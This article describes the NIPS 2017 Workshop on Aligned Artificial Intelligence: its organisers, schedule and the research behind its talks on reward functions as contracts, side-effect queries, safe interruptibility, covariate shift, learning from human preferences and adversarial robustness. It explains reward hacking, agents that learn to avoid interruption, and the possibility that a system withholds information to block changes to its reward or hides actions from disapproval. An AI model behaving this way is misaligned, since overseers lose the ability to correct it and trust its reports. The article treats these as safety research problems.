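# The NIPS 2017 Workshop on Aligned Artificial Intelligence

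## What the conference record shows: aims, organisers and programme

The Workshop on Aligned Artificial Intelligence was a one-day research meeting about how to build AI systems that pursue the goals people actually have for them. It took place in Long Beach, California, on Saturday 9 December 2017, the last day of that year's Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems. The conference, then called NIPS and now NeurIPS, is one of the leading ones in machine learning. Five researchers organised the workshop. Eleven people gave ten talks, twelve presented posters, and the day closed with an open discussion.

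Papers in the main NIPS programme went through competitive peer review, whereas each workshop had its own organisers, who invited speakers and reviewed submissions more lightly. NeurIPS's *NIPS 2017 Call for Post-Conference Symposia & Workshops* (2017) invited proposals for informal meetings on open problems and controversial issues, with seven hours of sessions a day, a medium-sized audience and no more than twelve talks. The suggested topics ranged from neuroscience to industrial applications and did not include safety or alignment, but the call allowed anything "relevant to an appreciable fraction of the NIPS community". A slot in the workshop programme is therefore evidence that the conference organisers expected alignment to interest a fair share of attendees, but not that NIPS reviewers had vetted the work.

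### Aims

The fullest surviving statement of the workshop's purpose is *Aligned Artificial Intelligence*, the description that its organisers, Hadfield-Menell, Steinhardt and colleagues, wrote for the conference site. They argued that a helpful agent "needs to be aligned with the objectives of its stakeholders". Value alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its users and society want, and not merely what someone literally told it to pursue. The organisers expected misaligned incentives to be a common problem with machines, as they noted it already is with people. For example, a call-centre worker paid by the number of calls completed has a reason to hang up early.

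Their one technical example was reward hacking, a problem in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A rule called a reward function scores the agent for each state or action. Good reward functions are hard to write. In a notice about a paper at the same conference, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley (CHAI, 2017) reproduced an explanation that designers choose a reward that works in the training scenarios they have in mind, but the agent then meets something else, such as a new type of terrain. Reward hacking occurs when an agent scores highly on the specified reward in a way its designer did not want. In a well-known case from 2016, a boat in a racing game looped in place to pick up points and never won the race.

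The organisers called this sort of thing "not uncommon". Many reinforcement learning researchers would have seen it in their own experiments, and a reader could accept the problem without accepting any forecast about future machines. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) had already listed reward hacking and side effects (unwanted changes an agent makes to its surroundings) among five practical research problems about accidents, and had traced both to a wrong objective function. Jacob Steinhardt, one of the workshop's organisers, and Paul Christiano, one of its speakers, co-wrote that paper with others.

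The description then set out three central challenges.

*Learning complex rewards that reflect human preferences.* Nobody can write down a score for kitchen tidiness that covers every case, but most people can recognise a tidy kitchen. A system might therefore learn the score from people, by asking which of two outcomes they prefer (preference elicitation) or by inferring their goals from what they do (inverse reinforcement learning). The organisers also listed demonstrations, feedback and "meaningful oversight" under this heading.

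*Engineering reliable AI systems.* The organisers named three sources of failure: distributional shift, models that rest on false assumptions, and adversarial data, which someone has altered to make a model go wrong. Distributional shift is a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it meets in use, as when a delivery robot that learned to steer in summer has to cope with snow. The remedies they suggested included adversarial training, in which a model is trained on adversarial data, and "KWIK-style" learning. A KWIK ("knows what it knows") learner must either predict accurately or indicate that it cannot.

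*Dealing with bounded rationality and incomplete information.* A system that treats every instruction and choice as exact evidence of what its user wants will draw the wrong conclusions. Someone who asks an assistant for the cheapest flight may forget to mention that they cannot travel overnight, click on the wrong option, or choose badly when tired. The organisers applied the point to machines as well, which also act with limited information and computing time.

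One question in the description, how to design systems that fit the values of society at large, had no challenge of its own. The challenges mostly concern a single system and the people who instruct it, with little on what to do when those people disagree. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, addressed this more directly at its own value alignment workshop in Long Beach the same weekend. Its organisers emphasised questions such as "Whose values do we align to?" The two events are easy to confuse in later accounts.

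People on the NIPS programme also used the term "alignment" in different ways. Goodfellow (2017) defined it as "learning and respecting human preferences" in the slides for his talk, *Adversarial Robustness for Aligned AI*. This definition is broad enough to count ordinary image recognition as alignment work.

### The organisers and their earlier workshops

The five organisers were Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Jacob Steinhardt, David Duvenaud, David Krueger and Anca Dragan. The programme lists no affiliations, so they are taken here from other documents. Steinhardt's *CfP* (2016), a call for papers for an earlier workshop, places Hadfield-Menell at Berkeley, Steinhardt at Stanford and Duvenaud at Toronto. Dragan was also at Berkeley, where CHAI named her as one of its co-principal investigators. Krueger's affiliation comes from a source published after the workshop, *AI Research Considerations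 for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020), which lists him at MILA, the machine learning institute at the Université de Montréal. Only two of the five were from Berkeley, so it would be a mistake to describe the workshop as a CHAI event.

Steinhardt, Hadfield-Menell and Duvenaud had run a similar workshop exactly a year earlier, on 9 December 2016, at NIPS in Barcelona. It was called Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild, and they organised it with Adrian Weller of Cambridge and Percy Liang of Stanford. Its sponsors were the Open Philanthropy Project, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge. CSER counted 29 papers and said it backed the event because regular workshops of this kind "embed safety in the wider field" and give researchers somewhere to publish. Since CSER was describing its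 own grant, its account is much better evidence of what it intended than of what the workshop achieved. It does show that at least one funder already saw NIPS workshops as a way into mainstream machine learning a year before the Aligned Artificial Intelligence workshop.

The workshop already included work on value alignment in 2016, under its older name. Krakovna (2016), in *AI Safety Highlights from NIPS 2016*, picked out three papers from that year's workshop in Barcelona. Stuart Armstrong and Jan Leike studied an agent that learns its reward function while also trying to maximise reward, and so has an incentive to manipulate the learning. Smitha Milli, Hadfield-Menell and Stuart Russell looked at the drawbacks of making agents too compliant about being switched off. Zachary Lipton and colleagues gave an agent an "intrinsic fear", a running estimate of how likely a state is to lead to catastrophe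 within some number of steps. Leike returned as a speaker in 2017.

The reliability workshop ran again on 11 August 2017, at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Sydney. The programme book of ICML (2017) lists Hadfield-Menell, Steinhardt, Weller and Milli as its organisers. Two of them also ran the December workshop.

The five themes in 2016 were robustness to novel or hostile inputs, awareness of a system's own limits, adaptation to changed environments, value learning, and monitoring. By August 2017 the list covered only robustness, awareness and adaptation, with a passing mention of monitoring and none of value learning. In December, value learning came first and gave the workshop its title. Robustness, awareness and adaptation now shared one heading. Monitoring was divided between two headings, with oversight under rewards and human inspection under reliability.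 The heading on fallible users and incomplete instructions was new, although Steinhardt had asked in 2016 how a system should act when it is uncertain about its value function.

So the priorities had changed more than the subject. The examples in the 2016 call were self-driving cars and automated surgical assistants, which have to keep working when their inputs are strange. A machine can do this and still pursue the wrong objective, and the 2017 title emphasises this second kind of failure. The title was perhaps also bolder, since any engineer would endorse "reliable", while "aligned" came from a smaller literature on AI safety. Its use at NIPS is weak evidence that the term had become respectable there. An equally good explanation is that Hadfield-Menell and Steinhardt had covered reliability in August and wanted the December meeting to take up what they had left out, and no statement from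 the organisers settles which is right.

### The programme

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published a timed schedule, which looks like this with the breaks left out.

| Time | Session | Speaker |
|---|---|---|
| 9:15–9:30 | Opening remarks | Dylan Hadfield-Menell |
| 9:30–9:35 | Short talk: Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning | Hadrien Hendrikx |
| 9:45–10:15 | Talk: Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects in Factored Markov Decision Processes | Satinder Singh |
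| 10:15–10:30 | Contributed talk: Robust Covariate Shift with Exact Loss Functions | Anqi Liu |
| 11:00–11:30 | Talk: Adversarial Robustness for Aligned AI | Ian Goodfellow |
| 11:30–12:00 | Talk: Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment | Gillian Hadfield |
| 13:15–13:45 | Talk: Learning from Human Feedback | Paul Christiano |
| 13:45–14:00 | Contributed talk: Finite Supervision Reinforcement Learning | William Saunders and Eric Langlois |
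| 14:00–14:15 | Contributed talk: Safer Classification by Synthesis | William Wang |
| 14:15–15:00 | Poster session | Twelve presenters |
| 15:30–16:00 | Talk: Machine Learning for Human Deliberative Judgment | Owain Evans |
| 16:00–16:30 | Talk: Learning Reward Functions | Jan Leike |
| 16:30–17:00 | Informal technical discussion: Open Problems in AI Alignment | None listed |

Three of the six half-hour speakers worked at AI laboratories. Goodfellow was at Google Brain, his affiliation on the slides for *Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2017), a talk at another workshop at the same conference. Christiano was at OpenAI and Leike at DeepMind. The other three worked at universities. Singh, a computer scientist, was at Michigan, Evans was at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Hadfield, a law professor, was at the University of Southern California. Among the contributed speakers,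 William Wang was at Berkeley, judging by *Safer Classification by Synthesis* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2017), a paper with the same title as his talk.

Judging by their titles alone, the talks fit the three challenges reasonably well. Christiano, Leike, Evans, and Saunders and Langlois dealt with learning from people, Goodfellow, Liu and Wang with reliability, and Singh and Hadfield with incomplete instructions. Hendrikx's talk, on whether people can safely interrupt learning agents, falls slightly outside these three categories.

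The programme gave three hours to half-hour talks, an hour and a half to contributed talks and posters, and half an hour to open discussion. The conference had said it would favour workshops with contributed work and a significant share of discussion. This workshop had a good deal of contributed work but not much discussion. No minutes of the discussion were published, which is unfortunate because a list of the problems this group considered unsolved in 2017 would be useful.

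### Posters and papers

The schedule lists twelve poster presenters but not the titles of their posters. Three of them, Anqi Liu, William Saunders and William Wang, also gave contributed talks. The others were Amanda Askell, Peter Eckersley, Angelina Wang, Candice Schumann, Patrick Jaillet, Bryan Kian Hsiang Low, Quoc Nguyen, Yaodong Yang and Rafal Muszynski. Only one paper can be linked to these names with some confidence using other documents.

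Askell and Eckersley showed a poster on ethics and objective functions. Eckersley thanked Askell in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) for presenting an early version at NIPS 2017, and Eckersley's homepage also lists the work as a poster there. Neither source names the workshop, but both people are on its list. The paper starts from proofs in population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different people exist. These proofs show that several principles most people find compelling together produce a cycle, in which each outcome must be better than the one before and the first must be better than the last. No single ranking of outcomes can satisfy all of these principles, so a machine with an ordinary utility function has to violate at least one. Eckersley thinks that learning the function from human feedback does not help, because people's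 pairwise judgements contain the same conflict.

Eckersley proposed making the machine uncertain, for example by giving it a probability distribution over rankings. Some risk of violating a principle remains, and he calculated its minimum. If *n* principles form a cycle of *n* steps, every possible ranking violates at least one of them. The probabilities of violating each principle must therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one of them must be 1/*n* or more. With four principles, some principle has at least a 25% chance of being violated, however the uncertainty is spread. The proof holds, but it is much less clear how a machine should act on such uncertainty. Eckersley conceded that none of the options for a machine that cannot decide between outcomes (doing nothing, asking a supervisor or choosing at random) is ideal. It is unknown how much of this was on the 2017 poster.

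The links between the other presenters and particular papers are guesses or missing. William and Angelina Wang co-wrote the classification paper and probably presented it, and Liu and Saunders probably presented the work from their talks. Nothing connects Yang, Nguyen, Low, Jaillet or Schumann to a particular paper. Some presenters shared a poster, so the twelve names probably represent fewer than twelve papers. This number can't be safely compared with the 29 papers from 2016, because that figure covers a whole workshop and no list of accepted papers for 2017 has been found.

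The same goes for the workshop's own website, its call for papers and any list of sponsors. The conference's pages for individual talks add little. Those for Liu's *Robust Covariate Shift with Exact Loss Functions* (2017) and Leike's *Learning Reward Functions* (2017) have no abstracts. Goodfellow's slides are the only direct record of what a speaker prepared for the day. For the other talks, the best guide is what the speakers published around the same time.

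## Theory and conceptual argument presented at the workshop

Four of the talks were mainly theoretical. Each dealt with a situation the designer had not planned for: a gap in the instructions, a change the user might mind, an interruption during training, or data unlike the training data. Hadrien Hendrikx's paper came out eight months before the workshop. The papers for the other three talks came out afterward, so they may include ideas the speakers did not yet have at the workshop.

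### Reward functions as incomplete contracts

Gillian Hadfield's talk compared reward functions with contracts. She and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, one of the workshop's organisers, published the comparison the following April in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018). The paper begins with the principal-agent problem from economics, in which a principal, such as a shop owner, hires an agent, such as a manager, whose interests differ from her own. In theory, the principal could remove the conflict with a complete contingent contract, which fixes the agent's reward for every action in every possible situation. A reward function likewise assigns a value to every action in every state. If it were complete and correct, a machine that pursued its reward would do what people wanted.

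In practice, contracts have gaps. When a seller promises to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, neither party means the promise to hold if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten, even if the contract doesn't list those exceptions. Economists therefore treat incomplete contracts as normal and study how to write good ones. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield wanted AI researchers to treat reward functions the same way, because they considered errors in reward functions "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

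Most of the reasons contracts have gaps also apply to AI reward functions. People cannot think of everything, and drafting terms for the cases they do think of takes time and money. Some terms are useless because no court could verify whether anyone had met them, just as some goals cannot be taught to a machine with any known technique. People also leave gaps on purpose, because they expect to know more later and can then renegotiate or let a judge decide. Designers do something similar when they start with a rough reward and plan to revise it. Strategic silence applies less well to AI. A party to a contract may avoid mentioning a problem because doing so would reveal private information, whereas machines do not bargain over their rewards. Even so, a powerful system that predicted a change to its reward function might withhold information to prevent it.

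The comparison allows some results from economics to be applied to reward hacking. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that if an employer can measure only some of an agent's tasks, strong rewards for those tasks can make the overall outcome worse. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores will spend more time on test practice and less on creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may work better. Similarly, a designer who can reward a self-driving car precisely for speed, but only crudely for courtesy to other drivers, may have to weaken the reward for speed. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) bases a general theory of reward hacking on the 1991 result.

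Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield themselves raised the objection that employees have interests of their own, whereas a machine's goal comes from its designer. They replied that the designer supplies only the stated reward, and that a conflict of interest arises whenever that reward differs from what people want. This seems right, and it applies even to machines that are not especially clever, such as the boat that looped in place to collect points.

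Their main claim was that law and custom fill the gaps in human contracts. They borrowed an example from Amodei and colleagues, in which a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room and later finds a vase in its path. If its reward depends only on the boxes, it will knock the vase over. A human mover with an equivalent contract would walk around the vase. She knows that courts and employers will treat the contract as if it included a term against breaking things, and that she may have to pay for the damage, lose her job or feel ashamed.

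Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield did not think anyone could simply program the right norms into a machine, because a full list of norms, like a complete contract, is impossible to write. For example, if the boxes hold medical equipment that patients urgently need, perhaps the mover should knock over the vase, unless the patients consider it sacred. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield proposed building machines that predict which actions a particular community would punish or criticise and count those actions as negatives. They saw this as separate from learning preferences, because a norm is a pattern in a group's behaviour and cannot be reduced to what each member prefers. Shah (2018), in *The Alignment Newsletter #3*, a digest of alignment research, singled out this part of the paper for praise.

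One weakness of the proposal is that fines and exclusion do not obviously affect a machine. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield accepted that outside penalties would be hard to apply to machines, and suggested an artificial counterpart to guilt, in which the machine would incur a loss whenever it predicted that people would judge an action wrongful. But the machine would have to learn to make these predictions from limited experience, and they could fail in the unforeseen cases where it needs them. It might also hide its actions to avoid disapproval. Finally, a machine that can learn any community's norms can learn cruel ones.

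*Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) still described the implications of incomplete contracting for language models as underexplored. Hadfield has since co-authored two experiments on whether these models can pick up unfamiliar norms. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) placed a model in a group that answered difficult exam questions together. The group followed an arbitrary rule, such as replacing "because" with a made-up word, and refused to share its reasoning with a newcomer that broke it. Newcomers that had only a memory of earlier rounds mostly failed to learn the rule. Extra components for inferring norms helped, but the models then also copied harmless quirks that nobody enforced, even when the researchers penalised them for it.

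*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same ability in a simulated world of cafés and shops. A newcomer had 200 steps to infer a hidden rule, such as which door to leave by, while a red cross marked anyone who broke it. The newcomer then had to complete new tasks without breaking the rule. Of the language models tested, which included Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best managed this in 55.3% of trials. Models sometimes corrected themselves after being sanctioned, but learned little from seeing others sanctioned.

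These results support the claim that reading norms is a distinct skill, but they probably understate machines' progress on the vase example. Both teams chose arbitrary rules so that models could not rely on what they had learned from human writing, which contains plenty of evidence that people dislike broken vases. Local rules that nobody has written down remain difficult for machines.

### Asking about side effects

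A machine that does not know whether its user would mind a side effect of its task, such as a broken vase, can also ask. Satinder Singh's talk, *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects in Factored Markov Decision Processes* (2017), was about choosing which possible side effects to ask about. Zhang, Durfee and Singh set out the method in full in the corresponding paper, *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (July 2018).

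A Markov decision process is a standard model of step-by-step decisions. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each action in each state. In a factored process, each state consists of features such as the robot's position, whether a door is open and whether the carpet is clean. The robot knows that it may change some features and must not change others. It does not know whether it may change the rest, so it leaves them alone until the user gives permission. A policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, is safely optimal if it earns the most reward possible under these restrictions.

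The user does not want to answer a question about every object in the building, so Zhang and colleagues let the robot ask one question, about at most *k* features. The robot chooses the question with the smallest maximum regret. Let *u*(*q*, *c*) be the value of the best safe policy after the robot asks about the features in *q*, when *c* is the set of features the user would allow it to change. The maximum regret of *q* is the largest value of *u*(*q′*, *c*) − *u*(*q*, *c*) over every question *q′* of the same size and every possible *c*.

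Suppose a robot has three routes to a switch. Route A is worth 10 but dirties a carpet, route B is worth 8 but moves a box, and route C is worth 4 and is always safe. The robot can ask about either the carpet or the box.

| What the user would allow | Value after asking about the carpet | Value after asking about the box |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4 | 4 |
| Carpet only | 10 | 4 |
| Box only | 4 | 8 |
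| Both | 10 | 8 |

If the robot asks about the carpet, the worst case is that the user would allow only the box. The robot then takes route C, worth 4, when asking about the box would have led to a route worth 8, so the regret is 4. If the robot asks about the box, the worst case is that the user would allow only the carpet, and the regret is 10 − 4 = 6. The robot should therefore ask about the carpet.

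The maximin rule, which sounds more cautious, picks the option with the best worst outcome. It can't choose between the two questions here, because either may leave the robot with 4. Kevin Regan and Craig Boutilier had already used regret to choose questions about rewards in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, where regret-based policies did much better than maximin policies. But minimax regret ignores how likely each answer is, and a robot with good information about its user's habits should use that information. If the user has an 80% chance of allowing the box and a 20% chance of allowing the carpet, asking about the box yields 7.2 on average and asking about the carpet yields 5.2.

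Computing these values for every possible question quickly becomes impractical. Zhang and colleagues' algorithm first finds the features worth asking about. It computes the best policy assuming the user allows everything, and notes which unknown features that policy changes. It then locks combinations of those features and solves the problem again until no new features appear. In their example of an office with carpets, boxes and doors, four features mattered, and the algorithm had to solve only five of the 16 combinations. The algorithm then searches for the best question, skipping those it can prove are no better than one it has already checked.

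They tested the method in 1,500 simulated trials on a six-by-six grid with ten randomly placed carpets. It always found a question as good as the one found by exhaustive search, and took far less time as *k* grew. A faster heuristic that built up the question greedily did about as well on small questions but worse on larger ones. The gap was widest when the robot could ask about four or so of ten relevant features. When it could ask about nearly all of them, even random questions were good enough.

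The same three researchers later studied the harder case in which the robot starts without a known safe policy. Their algorithm in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (2020) is designed to ask about as few side effects as possible until it finds a safe policy or proves that none exists.

### Interrupting agents while they learn

People may also need to step in while a machine is working. An off switch is easy to install, but a machine that learns by trial and error may learn to avoid situations in which people use it. In 2016 Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong defined a safely interruptible agent as, roughly, one that still learns the policy that would be best if the interruptions stopped. Hendrikx's talk was about groups of agents and shared its title with an April 2017 paper by El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized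 Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. The paper illustrates the problem with two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Each car earns reward for speed and loses a little for following too closely. Adam, in front, sometimes takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he is afraid to brake when Bob's car is right behind him. Bob's car therefore learns to tailgate, so Adam can't brake when it snows and he needs to.

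Nobody interrupted Bob's car, so protecting each agent from the effects of its own interruptions is not enough. Optimality is also an unworkable standard, because the best policy for one agent depends on what the others do, and the agents' policies may never stabilize. El Mhamdi and colleagues instead proposed *dynamic safe interruptibility*, which has two conditions. First, the agents must keep trying every action in every state, even as the probability that they obey an interruption rises towards 1. Second, given the current state, actions and estimates of future reward, the next change in those estimates must not depend on the probability of an interruption.

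Agents that observe each other's actions can meet both conditions. Each keeps a table of the reward it expects from every combination of actions. An interruption changes which combinations occur, but not their results. The proof requires enough exploration and an update rule that does not depend on interruptions, such as the one in Q-learning, a standard method. The disadvantage is the size of the table, which for ten agents with five actions each needs nearly ten million entries per state, compared with five for an agent that tracks only its own actions.

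El Mhamdi and colleagues proved that the same conditions are not enough for agents that do not observe each other. In their counterexample, two agents each choose 0 or 1 and earn a reward only if they match. Suppose the second agent currently prefers 1, chooses at random a fifth of the time, and receives interruptions that instruct it to play 1. Without interruptions, it plays 0 in 10% of rounds. If it obeys an interruption 90% of the time, this falls to 1%. Choosing 0 then earns the first agent a reward a tenth as often as it would without interruptions. The first agent sees only its own choices and rewards, so it cannot tell that interruptions are the cause.

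They proposed telling every agent when an interruption has happened anywhere in the group, and discarding that step from the training data. Hendrikx's paper was also in the main conference, and in the reviews that NIPS (2017) published, a reviewer challenged one step of the proof, where a condition on the agents' actions seemed to be missing. The conclusion still appears to hold. In this model, an interruption takes effect before the agents act, so in the remaining steps they all behave exactly as they would have without interruptions.

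Another reviewer thought discarding data was too drastic. If people independently interrupt each of 20 agents 10% of the time, only about 12% of the steps are left to learn from. The agents are also slow to start obeying interruptions. Under one of the schedules in the paper, with its constant set to 1, two agents obey 99% of interruptions only after 10,000 visits to the same state, and each additional agent multiplies that number by 100. El Mhamdi and colleagues pointed out that they had designed the schedule for an operator who tries to interrupt every agent at every step, and that faster schedules should work in practice. They also acknowledged that if a group of agents could settle into several stable patterns of behaviour, interruptions might still push it towards one of them.

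### Prediction beyond the training data

Anqi Liu's contributed talk was about distributional shift, the mismatch between a system's training data and the data it is used on. If the mismatch can be of any kind, the training data are no guide to the new data, so researchers make assumptions about it. Under *covariate shift*, the inputs change but their relationship to the correct answers stays the same. For example, a medical model might be trained on young patients and then used on older ones, for whom the same test results indicate the same disease with the same probability.

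The paper closest to Liu's talk, *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (Liu and Ziebart, 2017), came out under a different title on 28 December 2017, less than three weeks after the talk. Liu and Ziebart were dissatisfied with the usual remedy for covariate shift, which gives more weight to training examples that resemble the cases the model is used on. If one training example in a hundred represents a group that makes up half of those cases, its weight is 50, and the predictions may depend largely on that one example.

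They treated prediction as a game. The predictor chooses probabilities for the possible answers, and an imaginary opponent chooses the true probabilities to make the predictor do as badly as possible, but the opponent must reproduce certain averages from the training data. This constrains the opponent less where training data are scarce, so the predictor's best strategy is to be less confident there. In one version of the method, a prediction made with 95% confidence for an input equally common in training and in use would drop to about 57% if the input were ten times rarer in training than in use.

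Earlier versions could minimise only log loss, which penalises a predictor for giving the right answer a low probability. Liu and Ziebart extended the method to other measures, including the plain error rate, which is probably what "exact loss functions" meant in the talk's title. In tests on four standard datasets with artificial shifts, their classifier was more accurate than the alternatives on three and statistically tied on the fourth. It classified 75.7% of spam examples correctly, against 72.4% for a standard method. The reweighted version of the standard method had exactly the same average accuracy as the ordinary version on all four datasets, which suggests that the weights had very little effect, so the experiment is not much of a test against reweighting.

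### What the proofs depend on

The positive results are all conditional. Liu and Ziebart proved that their method approaches the best achievable worst-case loss as training data accumulate, but only if it has accurate estimates of how common each input is in training and in use. These estimates are hardest to make where data are scarce. El Mhamdi and colleagues proved their guarantees for agents that store a separate value for every state and action, and left neural networks to future work. Zhang and colleagues assumed that the robot has a complete model of its surroundings and that the user answers correctly. They also showed that approximations in choosing the question cannot make the robot unsafe, as long as its final policy respects the user's restrictions.

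Hadfield's argument suggests that the complete model is the hardest of these conditions to meet, because whoever lists the features is no more likely to think of everything than someone who writes a contract. If the list includes the door but not the cat, the user may say that the door can stay open, and the robot will let the cat out without breaking any rule. Negative results depend less on having a complete model. The counterexample with two agents and two actions is enough to show that Q-learning and thorough exploration do not make independent agents safely interruptible in general, and adding realism will not change that.

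## Experimental work presented at the workshop

Most of the remaining talks were about systems that learn from examples of human judgement instead of a list of what matters. A designer who would never think to list the cat can still show a system many examples and let it learn the pattern. Paul Christiano discussed how much a machine can learn this way from a few hours of human effort. Ian Goodfellow, speaking roughly two hours earlier, argued that whatever a machine learns will contain errors, and that an agent trying to score highly will find them.

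### Learning a reward from comparisons

The programme gives only the title of Christiano's talk, *Learning from Human Feedback*. Goodfellow used the same name on a slide that day for OpenAI's work on teaching a simulated robot to do backflips, so the talk was almost certainly about the paper reporting that work, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). Jan Leike, its second author, also spoke at the workshop.

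A good backflip is easier to recognise than to define in a written scoring rule, and it is hard to demonstrate with a one-legged robot. People could score the robot's attempts themselves, but reinforcement learning may need thousands of hours of practice, which is too much for people to watch. Christiano and colleagues therefore trained a second neural network, called a reward model, to predict people's judgements and score the attempts for them.

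Three processes run at the same time. In the first, the agent practises, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to collect more of the predicted reward. In the second, a person watches pairs of clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and says which is better, that they are equally good, or that they can't be compared. The third updates the reward model to fit all the comparisons so far, which changes what the agent tries to do next.

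To fit the model, Christiano and colleagues needed a rule connecting rewards to choices. If *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the predicted rewards summed over each clip, the probability that a person prefers the first is

exp(*R*₁) / (exp(*R*₁) + exp(*R*₂)).

With summed rewards of 2 and 1, the predicted probability is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. Only the difference matters, so sums of 10 and 9 give the same result. Chess ratings also use the difference in points to predict how often the stronger player wins. If the person chooses the second clip, training raises its summed reward relative to the first clip's. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers the 73% to 71% and caps the predicted probability of any choice at 95%.

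The method was first tested on tasks that already had a score, which was hidden from the agent. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match ordinary reinforcement learning with the true score. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons each, were more mixed. In the driving game Enduro, the agent did better than the same kind of algorithm trained on the true score, because people gave it credit for getting close to other cars before it could pass any. In Qbert it never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. People spent between half an hour and five hours giving feedback on each task. Each result with human feedback comes from a single run, so small differences between games mean little.

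The backflip task had no built-in score to hide from the robot. The simulated robot took 900 comparisons and less than an hour to learn to flip, land upright and repeat. The researchers also taught a two-legged robot to run on one leg, and a car in Enduro to stay level with the traffic. They gave the feedback for these three behaviours themselves, whereas contractors had judged most of the earlier tasks.

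When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start and none during training, the agent sometimes learned in Pong to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played endless rallies. The reward model had captured only part of the goal, and the agent maximised that part. This is reward hacking with a learned reward, and they concluded that people have to keep giving feedback as the agent changes.

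The method, now usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became a standard way to train language models. Christiano co-wrote *Learning to Summarize with Human Feedback* (2020), in which people compared summaries instead of video clips, and OpenAI later used the same approach to train models to follow instructions in general. In the interview *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) credits him with inventing RLHF, but the 2017 paper cited work on learning from human ratings and rankings going back to 2011. It presented its own contribution as making the idea work, at a reasonable cost, on much harder tasks.

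### Judgements that take longer

Christiano's contractors answered most questions in three to five seconds, which is long enough to judge a backflip but not medical advice or a criminal trial. Owain Evans's talk, *Machine Learning for Human Deliberative Judgment*, was about predicting what people would conclude if they had time to think. Ought, the research organisation that worked with him, has a project page called *Predicting Slow Judgments* that links to slides from "a NIPS 2017 workshop", probably this one.

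In the slides *Predicting Slow Judgment*, Evans describes a slow judgement as one that takes a long time because the person has to reason in steps, run experiments or consult experts. An agent could use such judgements to choose the action that people would most approve of after reflection. Slow judgements are hard to collect, so the team wanted to predict them from signals that are easier to collect, such as quick guesses. The code repository for *Predicting Slow Judgments* gives the example of a blog post claiming that a city council had voted to impeach its mayor. A reader can guess at once whether this is true, but has to do some research to be sure.

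The team built a web app in which people made rough numerical estimates, checked political statements and evaluated machine learning papers. The report on the project, *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018), came out seven months after the workshop. The project was not a success by academic standards. The team joked on the title slide of a later presentation, *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments*, that it had found a clever way to spend a million dollars and "get no conference paper out of it". Predicting deliberative judgments has since become more important, because people now ask language models for the kinds of answer that take a long time to check.

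Leike's talk, *Learning Reward Functions*, may have overlapped with Christiano's, given their joint paper. Leike later set out his views in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), written with David Krueger, one of the workshop's organisers, and others. The paper proposed learning a reward function from a user and training an agent to maximise it, as in the backflip experiment. Agents trained this way would eventually help people judge harder tasks. William Saunders and Eric Langlois gave a contributed talk, *Finite Supervision Reinforcement Learning*. The title suggests a limit on how much human supervision the agent can use, but the programme gives no further description.

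### The agent as an attacker

The main point of Goodfellow's slides was that anyone who wants to use alignment to guarantee safety will "probably need to solve the adversarial robustness problem first". Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone chooses its inputs to make it fail.

Such inputs, called adversarial examples, can look ordinary. An attacker with access to an image classifier can calculate, for every pixel, whether making it slightly lighter or darker would push the classifier towards a wrong answer, and then change all the pixels at once. Goodfellow had argued in 2014 that the attack works because neural networks behave too much like linear functions, in which tiny effects add up. Suppose a linear model multiplies each of 3,000 pixel values by a weight of 0.1 or −0.1 and adds up the results. Changing each value by 0.03 in the worst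 direction shifts the total by 9, although nobody looking at the picture would notice. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out.

Adversarial examples matter for alignment because an agent maximising a learned reward conducts much the same search as an attacker. Suppose the reward model is right about almost every plan but gives a very high score to one terrible plan in a million. An agent that picked plans at random would almost never choose that plan, but an agent that searched them all for the highest score would choose it every time. Goodfellow concluded that maximising reward puts the model "under exactly the same situation as adversarial attack", and that high-level alignment strategies will fail if the models they are built from are not robust. He granted that human feedback makes reinforcement learning work better, citing the backflip, but asked whether feedback also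 makes it robust.

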